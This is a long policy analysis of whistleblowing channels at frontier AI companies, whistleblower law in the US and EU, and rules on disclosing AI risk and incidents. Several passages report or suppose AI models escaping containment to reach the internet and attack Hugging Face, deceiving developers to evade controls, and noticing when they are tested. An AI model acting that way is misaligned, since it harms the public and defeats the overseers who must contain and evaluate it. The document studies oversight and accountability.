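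Some of OpenAI's 2026 scores seem inconsistent with its policy. The institute gave it 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, which the Integrity Line offers, and 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives, which the policy lacks. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's questionnaire, in which the company said staff can report to a board member or committee. Swapping the two scores would leave the average at 5.4, since both items belong to the same group. A more important problem is that OpenAI got full marks for replying within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines cover only misconduct. Zeros for those two items would lower its average to 4.6.

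Even an accurate score would measure only what a company has promised. In the questionnaire for the December 2025 edition, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the strongest available answer on independence, that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. A reader can't tell whether anyone has used these powers.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. The institute considers Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined" by such behaviour.

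Outsiders could judge the channels much better if companies published how many reports they receive, how many lead to a change, how long that takes, and how many of the people who report later leave. AIWI's *AI Companies* finds that none of the major AI companies publishes such figures, and every company in the 2026 index scored 0 for measuring effectiveness. Anthropic has informally given some information about the use of its channel, in a review with METR. Publishing figures on reports is fairly normal in other industries. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

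AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that at least one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication. He would not name the company.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

Very little evidence shows how concerns are reported inside frontier AI companies. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system for reporting concerns. One person expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another, a former employee, said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on how to report.

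AIWI does not say how many interviews it did, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues. AIWI and Coventry University have since opened an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, but they do not seem to have published any results.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers keeping quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputation. Although AI workers are a much larger group than the staff of frontier companies, the finding matters for OpenAI, which relies on normal meetings as the first place to raise a safety concern.

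The Future of Life Institute has suggested judging companies by whether they publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No frontier AI company appears to have published such a survey.

### Evidence from other industries

Most whistleblowers try their employer first. About three quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, had already raised the matter internally, according to the agency's annual report for 2021, which AIWI cites. This does not mean that internal channels usually fail, because the figure leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem and who therefore never went to the SEC.

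AIWI studied six cases of publicly named AI whistleblowers and found the same order of events in each. The whistleblower first tried internal channels and went outside the company when those were not enough, and some change at the company followed.

Reporting internally can be risky. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Suppose that 75 of 100 whistleblowers go to their employer first, and that there are 20 cases of retaliation. Nineteen of those cases would fall on the 75 people (25%) and one on the other 25 (4%), so those who reported internally first would face about six times the risk. This is only a rough guide, because the 95% and 75% figures come from different groups of people. Part of the gap is also expected, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

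The best evidence in favour of internal channels comes from a 2020 study of hotline records by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies through NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic uses. They compared how many reports each company received with the fines and lawsuits it later faced.

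Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 article about an earlier version of the study, Stubben and Welch wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

The study was not an experiment, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. A well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Every company in the sample was a customer of the same hotline provider, so the study compares companies that received many reports with those that received few, and includes none without a hotline. Lawsuits also follow harm that has already happened, whereas the tester at OpenAI wants to prevent harm before it happens. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a low number of reports as proof that a company has no serious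 problems.

### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The company made the shuttle's booster rockets, which used rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through their joints. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and the forecast called for a night well below freezing. The engineers did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature of any earlier flight. Six months earlier, one of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in writing that the seals could cause a loss of life.

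In a conference call, managers at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters attacked the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for time to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch despite the engineers' objections, and the company faxed NASA a signed statement. The NASA managers on the call did not tell the senior officials who made the final decision that there had been an objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

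The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that those officials did not know about the first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

OpenAI's review is meant to catch this kind of failure, since Compliance asks whether the decision makers had enough information. But the answer is useful only if it comes before the launch, and at Thiokol the whole argument took one evening.

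In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as acceptable after earlier flights had survived it, and that the managers who approved the launch did not knowingly break rules. If she is right, a better channel for warnings might not have saved the crew, because the people receiving the warning might have seen nothing unusual in it.

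In 1987 NASA set up a confidential system in which an outside contractor takes reports and removes the reporter's name. In 2003, engineers who feared that debris had damaged the shuttle Columbia still failed to persuade managers to obtain images of it in orbit, and the seven crew members died when it broke up on re-entry.

### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Managers at Thiokol overruled their engineers, whereas several directors at OpenAI thought the chief executive was keeping things from them. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Almost all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

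Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview and few people there expected it to become famous. The claim about safety processes is more serious. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes a related incident in which Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the required safety review. Directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test.

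In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI about a memo he had written while he was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The 52-page memo, which the independent directors had requested, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said he sent it to them as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

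Much of his evidence came from screenshots supplied by Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he had not checked some of it with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. So the board received detailed allegations from two of the company's most senior people but did little to test them before it acted.

OpenAI's next board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust led to Altman's dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had been entitled to remove him but that his conduct did not require it, and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for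 him to respond.

These findings are compatible with much of what Toner said. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he withholds information about safety, even if they have no concerns about a particular product. OpenAI has never published the full review, so readers can't see how the lawyers assessed each of her examples.

The board also announced a whistleblower hotline, the Integrity Line, which OpenAI opened the following month. The hotline gives junior staff a better way to raise concerns than approaching someone informally in person. It would have helped Sutskever and Murati little, because they could already reach the directors. They needed someone outside the chief executive's control who could investigate him fairly.

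### Features of a better channel

People should be able to report concerns to a board committee or an outside body without going through management. The 2024 Right to Warn letter asked for such a route. Outsiders may need weeks to understand a problem that an engineer's colleagues would grasp in minutes, and the company has to trust them with its secrets. Whoever receives the reports also needs staff and money to check them, as OpenAI's directors found out. The people checking a complaint should hear the accused executive's side, but a powerful executive who is warned about a complaint could bury it, as Sutskever feared.

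The Challenger case suggests a simpler measure. An engineer who objects to a launch could write half a page that nobody else may edit, and whoever makes the final decision would have to read and sign it. Some staff would file objections just to protect themselves, and senior people might stop reading carefully. Company lawyers would also dislike the practice, because a signed warning is very useful to anyone who later sues. Requiring a fixed period before launch for answering objections would slow some releases, including many where the objection turned out to be wrong.

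Publishing the outcomes of internal reports would let employees judge a channel before they risk using it. Annual totals would not reveal trade secrets, which Transformer notes executives worry staff will release under the guise of whistleblowing. A bigger difficulty is that if a company receives nine reports in a year and only one is about model testing, colleagues may be able to work out who wrote it. Companies might therefore have to combine categories or years. A company that fears a bad headline could also discourage reports to keep the total low. A low total would be less likely to mislead if the company also published how many of its staff trust the channel.

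## What whistleblower law protects

A company can promise not to punish staff who report concerns, but if it fires one of them anyway, that employee needs a law to rely on. Most laws protect private-sector whistleblowers only when they report something illegal, a gap that signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter complained about.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the lawyers Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company whose testers find that its new model, with some coaxing, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Rivals are about to release their own models, so the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law to use against the company after a disaster, but until then nobody could be sure that it was breaking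 the law. An employee who reported it to a government agency beforehand might therefore lose her job and have no legal claim.

### California

Bullock and Arnold wrote before California passed SB 53, when the main protection for staff of frontier AI companies was section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It forbids an employer to retaliate against someone who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a law or regulation, even if she turns out to be wrong. She can report it to a government agency, a boss, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models for safety, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

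SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends this protection. It created new duties for AI companies, such as following their own published safety frameworks, and any employee can now report a breach of those duties as a violation of law. It also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law.

The second kind of protection applies only to "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include someone being injured because of a loss of control over a model. LawAI thinks the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

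A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. The definition on FindLaw requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

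- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition could cover a model with a small but "material" chance of killing 60 people, but would not cover one almost certain to kill 40. It would probably exclude Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical model, both because the damage is too small and because a person directs the attacks. SB 53 also forbids companies to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but that ban might not cover the hypothetical company's false account of its tests, because the danger is not catastrophic in the legal sense.

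Covered employees can report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee who can investigate it. According to FindLaw's text of the law, an employee who alleges retaliation in court must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

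This rule matters when outsiders can't establish a company's motive. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have fired the employee anyway, the company would lose, because clear and convincing evidence means considerably more than 60%. The court can also order a temporary remedy, such as giving the employee her job back, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

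SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees and to send monthly updates to those who use it. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. An employee who properly used the channel to report an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired her.

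### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. Serious harm to one person can be enough. Illinois added similar wording to its general law in 2025.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Such laws help whistleblowers most clearly by making more conduct illegal and therefore easier to report safely. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California's SB 53 usually gives them 15 days (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). An employee who knew that her company had kept quiet about an incident for a week could report a violation in New York,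 but in California the company might still have another week to disclose it.

### Federal and securities law

No single US federal law protects whistleblowers in every industry. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of danger, but only by government employees. Congress has protected private-sector workers one industry at a time. Federal law protects railway workers who report hazardous track, for example, but usually not AI researchers who report a hazardous model.

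Securities law may help some AI staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders or violations of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. They can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, and those who win a retaliation case can get their jobs back with lost pay. Anthropic's staff presumably gained this protection when its shares were listed in November 2026. An employee who found test results that made the company's statements to investors misleading could argue that she was reporting fraud, but she could not use the law if her only concern was that people might get hurt.

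Narrow definitions also left some employees unprotected under Sarbanes-Oxley. Two senators who wrote its whistleblower provision complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress changed the law that year to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the provision also covered contractors' staff.

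According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC's ban on obstructing reports covers confidentiality agreements, and the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people for tips by mid-2025.

Employees of federal contractors have separate protection, which could matter because several frontier AI companies sell to the government. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it's unclear whether a danger unrelated to the contract would count. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office (2026) announced that the Senate passed a bill that year to strengthen this protection.

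### The European Union

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers people whose contracts come under EU law. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and also relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and the European AI Office has an online tool for such reports. If the company dismisses her, it must prove that it did so for reasons other than the report. Each member state writes its own version of these rules, so remedies vary by country.

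The EU whistleblower directive mainly protects reports of actual or likely breaches of law, so workers who report a danger that breaks no law may still be unprotected. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger has probably broken the law. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Regulators may read this exception narrowly, since they expect information about a model's whole lifecycle, but companies could still argue that it covers models in testing.

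Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds, even if no one has broken the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

### The federal bill and its danger test

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. They could report it to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors, or colleagues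 with the authority to act.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

The danger test comes from the law for government employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe, and the government fired her. In 2010 a federal appeals court said the test depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. An employment tribunal ordered her reinstatement the following year, more than six years after she lost her job.

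SB 53 uses almost the same words in a different order and then adds its catastrophic threshold. The federal bill has no minimum number of deaths, so more road accidents could be enough, as in Chambers's case. Omitting a minimum may be the better choice, because an engineer can often tell that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it would hurt 5 people or 500.

Three senators from each party introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the House has its own version. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut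 that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still debating the contents of the defence bill at the end of November. It isn't publicly clear whether the whistleblower amendment will survive. If neither the amendment nor the original whistleblower bill passes before this Congress ends in early January, both will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

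### An engineer's warning

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco builds test environments for a large frontier AI company. Two days before a hacking test, she finds a flaw that might let the model reach the internet, as OpenAI's models did before they attacked Hugging Face. The table shows whether each law would protect her if the company fired her for telling one of four people about the flaw. The rows for New York and the EU assume she works there instead.

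| Law | Manager | Government office | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's danger rule | If she reasonably fears a catastrophe as defined | Same test; Attorney General or federal authority | No | No |
| California's general law | If she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law | Same test | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Same test; she must usually try to tell her employer first | No | No |
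| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only for shareholder fraud or SEC violations | Same test | No | No |
| EU directive | If a breach of the AI Act seems likely | Same test | Probably not | Sometimes |
| Federal bill, if passed | Probably, but unclear for a first warning | Same test; includes members of Congress | No | No |

In California, her main difficulty is the size of the harm. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. If she had predicted exactly what later happened, SB 53's danger rule might not have protected her. She would do better to argue that a model loose on the internet could have done far more harm, citing Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

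She could instead report a violation. If the company's published framework promises secure isolation and the environment already falls short of that, any employee can report the breach. Her position is less certain if the company will break its promise only when the test begins. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not specifically protecting people who warn, even internally, that a critical safety incident might happen.

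A covered employee reporting a danger must also choose the right government office. Companies report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 protects an employee who reports a danger there only if she is also reporting a violation. LawAI doubts that the law's term "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.

The federal bill has a different problem. It covers a company's failure to respond to a danger, but the company has not had a chance to respond when she first tells her manager. A court might still protect her, since somebody had approved a faulty environment. Her case would be much stronger if her manager told her to run the test anyway and she then reported that instruction.

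None of the US laws lists outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell, so an employee who wants to talk to them depends on the company's permission. This gap also affects the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Whatever OpenAI's real reasons for firing them, SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers doesn't cover conversations with METR or an outside safety researcher.

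Talking to a journalist is the riskiest choice in the United States. Chambers was protected when she talked to a newspaper because she worked for the government, but no comparable US law protects AI company staff. In the EU, the directive protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority and getting no proper action, usually within three months. That wouldn't help an employee concerned about a test two days away. But the directive also protects her if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that the authority would fail to act, or that she would suffer retaliation for reporting to it.

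### Secrets, false alarms and bad faith

AI companies fairly object that a broad law could let a disgruntled employee pass valuable secrets to a competitor. Legislators have mostly responded by restricting who may receive a report. An official is less likely than a reporter to publish a model's design. The federal bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse theft. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. It would not clearly protect an engineer who reports a legal but dangerous test.

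Details of a security flaw are harder to protect, because an attacker could use them even if no competitor saw them. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General's office to keep reports confidential, which is bad for both the company and the employee.

An employee whose warning turns out to be wrong is still protected if she had good reasons to believe it, but not if she was guessing. This seems the right balance, since nobody can be certain before a test whether a model will escape. Bullock and Arnold accept that the federal bill probably wouldn't cover highly speculative fears about the future, so it may exclude some of the concerns about extinction that AI staff talk about most.

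An employee who expects to lose her job could also file a report to make herself harder to fire. Under SB 53, the company can still dismiss her if it proves it would have done so without the report, and a temporary court order does not stop it from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. The federal bill, unlike the SEC's programme, offers no reward for tips, so people have less reason to report for money. But the company's burden of proof under SB 53 is heavy, and some companies will probably keep or pay off an employee they had good grounds to dismiss.

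### Gaps that supporters still see

The AI Whistleblower Initiative and another think tank support the federal bill but want Congress to amend it. In their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), they recommend dropping the words about a failure to respond, because a company could cite any token response as a defence. They are probably right, since the law for government employees works without those words, and the words create the uncertainty about the engineer's first warning.

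They also want to cover outside evaluators, who may discover that a company has reported test results selectively but are usually not its employees. The Supreme Court's 2014 decision protecting contractors' staff is a useful precedent, although a law would need even broader wording to cover evaluators who have no paid contract.

Double back pay may also undercompensate employees who receive much of their pay in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the cash, double back pay for a year comes to about $557,000, the same as she would have earned by keeping quiet. One proposed amendment would explicitly include equity. Another would cover employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they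 lose their job.

The federal bill would not cover violations of state law, and the states have written most of the AI rules an employee might see her company break. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones, according to one sponsor's office (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress passed both bills, employees could report breaches of the new federal duties. If it passed only the FRONTIER Act, they might have fewer state violations to report and would depend on whatever whistleblower protection that act contained. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the act's Democratic author is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

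Fines are too small to deter a large company. California can impose up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer under SB 53. The federal bill contains no fines, though a lawsuit could cost a company much more than California's fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and prison for managers who deliberately retaliate.

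LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. Better protection for employees would not solve this problem. If the engineer reports her concern to the Attorney General the day before the test, SB 53 may protect her job, but the Attorney General may have no power to stop the test.

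## What companies must disclose about risk, and what has been proposed

Some laws require companies themselves to disclose information about risk, so regulators don't have to rely on employees coming forward. California and the European Union already have such laws, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. What a company must disclose, and to whom, depends on the kind of information.

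| Information | Who must receive it, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A policy on catastrophic risk | The public, under California law; the EU's AI Office |
| Test results | The public, as a summary with each new model, under California law; the AI Office, in more detail |
| An incident | California's Office of Emergency Services; the AI Office |
| An overall risk assessment | The Office of Emergency Services, as a summary covering internal use; the AI Office, for models sold in the EU |
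| A leader's own estimate of the odds | Nobody |

None of these laws makes a company tell the public about an incident. Beyond what the laws require, the public learns mostly what companies volunteer. Safety frameworks and system cards began as voluntary disclosures, and by February 2025 METR could list frameworks from eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise that becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

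### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Kodama and Chen explain that it has stricter rules for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

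The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode AI complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker document, its "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on models used in-house. Anthropic can still follow its stricter voluntary policy, but California probably can't fine it for breaking that policy. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers Calvin's wider criticism by pointing to decisions that put the company at a disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53.

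SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows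 that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would count only if it met that last definition, and lawyers could argue either way. The deadline would depend on what "discovering" means. One team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet on 26 May, but the company linked its models to Hugging Face only on 20 July. A report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack, if the deadline ran from the May discovery, or on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public, if it ran from the July one.

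Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California exempts these summaries and the incident reports from its public records law. The office will publish anonymised information about incidents once a year from 2027. Nobody seems to have counted how many reports companies have filed, or how many were on time.

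New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its framework, which a reader of the framework can't do.

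### Confidential reports to the EU

EU rules require the most disclosure, but most of it goes only to officials. The AI Act's safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations used to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the code gives the AI Office a report on each model, with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The public gets a summary only where publishing one would help people assess or reduce the risk.

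Signatories also promise to bring in outside evaluators for each new model, unless it is at least about as safe as an earlier one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. Meta, which has not signed, must show in some other way that it meets the law.

| Incident under the EU code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
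| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the root cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how companies behave under threat of a fine. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders may not be able to judge this later either.

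### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists what each company should set up:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
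3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

An auditor's findings would therefore go to the company's own directors, and none of the four steps includes telling the public or a regulator. The accord also has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

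The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. *Incumbent Advantage*, a post on the blog AI Central, suggests that this possibility is the accord's real value to the companies, since they already have such controls and smaller competitors would have to build them. The post also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contain their agents and disclose incidents. An investigation that can compel testimony could reveal much more than the accord.

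The government has been secretive too. In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell what standards a model had to meet.

Individual members of Congress can only ask companies for information. A letter from Rep. Casar's office asks again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in Anthropic's tests, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter, of 10 August, had not addressed this question. Democrats will control both houses from January, which will let them issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats plan to look into AI companies' disclosure of incidents.

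### Risk factors in securities filings

Securities law, unlike the AI laws, is meant to protect investors. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a prospectus with a section on "risk factors", the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Courts consider both how likely an event is and how much it would matter, so even a small chance of ruin can be material.

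Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration documents contained a material falsehood or were misleading because they left something out. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A warning that something "could" happen may be misleading if it has already happened, and a federal appeals court allowed claims of this kind to proceed against Google's parent in 2021 and Facebook in 2023.

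Companies can also be liable for opinions they state in the documents they file to sell securities. In a 2015 case involving Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that such an opinion may be misleading if the company doesn't really hold it or leaves out facts that undercut it. A chief executive who privately put the risk of catastrophe at 25% would therefore risk liability by signing a prospectus that called it remote.

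People harmed by an AI system can use this law only if they bought shares, and how much they can recover depends on how far the share price fell. OpenAI, which is still private, has not had to publish a prospectus.

Anthropic confidentially submitted the first draft of its IPO filing to the SEC on 1 June. A version that Reuters saw in September had 261 main pages, with about 80 on risk factors and 48 describing the business, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. An earlier filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, had about 38 pages of risk factors out of 277. The version Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, which contains its warning about existential risks, had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

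Amodei has been blunter in public about the odds than Anthropic is in the risk factors quoted in the press, which include no odds or dates. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". A year later, he gave a time frame of 6 to 12 months when he warned about a swarm of agents. The risk factors describe what "could" happen and how it would affect the company. For example, Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which models that improve too fast for adequate safety measures "could adversely affect our business".

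Anthropic is franker about some of its weaknesses in its filings than Amodei is in his speeches. In the September version, it admitted that models may notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the October version, it acknowledged that flaws passed from one model to the next might be hard to detect. It also told investors in September that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call that month for slower progress.

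Companies can be sued for omitting a risk from a prospectus but rarely for including one, so their lawyers have every reason to list every risk. The State of AI, a commentary site, therefore gives too much weight to Anthropic's prospectus when it argues that the company's warnings mean something different now that it makes them under legal liability. The admissions about testing are more informative than the word "existential", because a company has less reason to volunteer them and customers may not like them.

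### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

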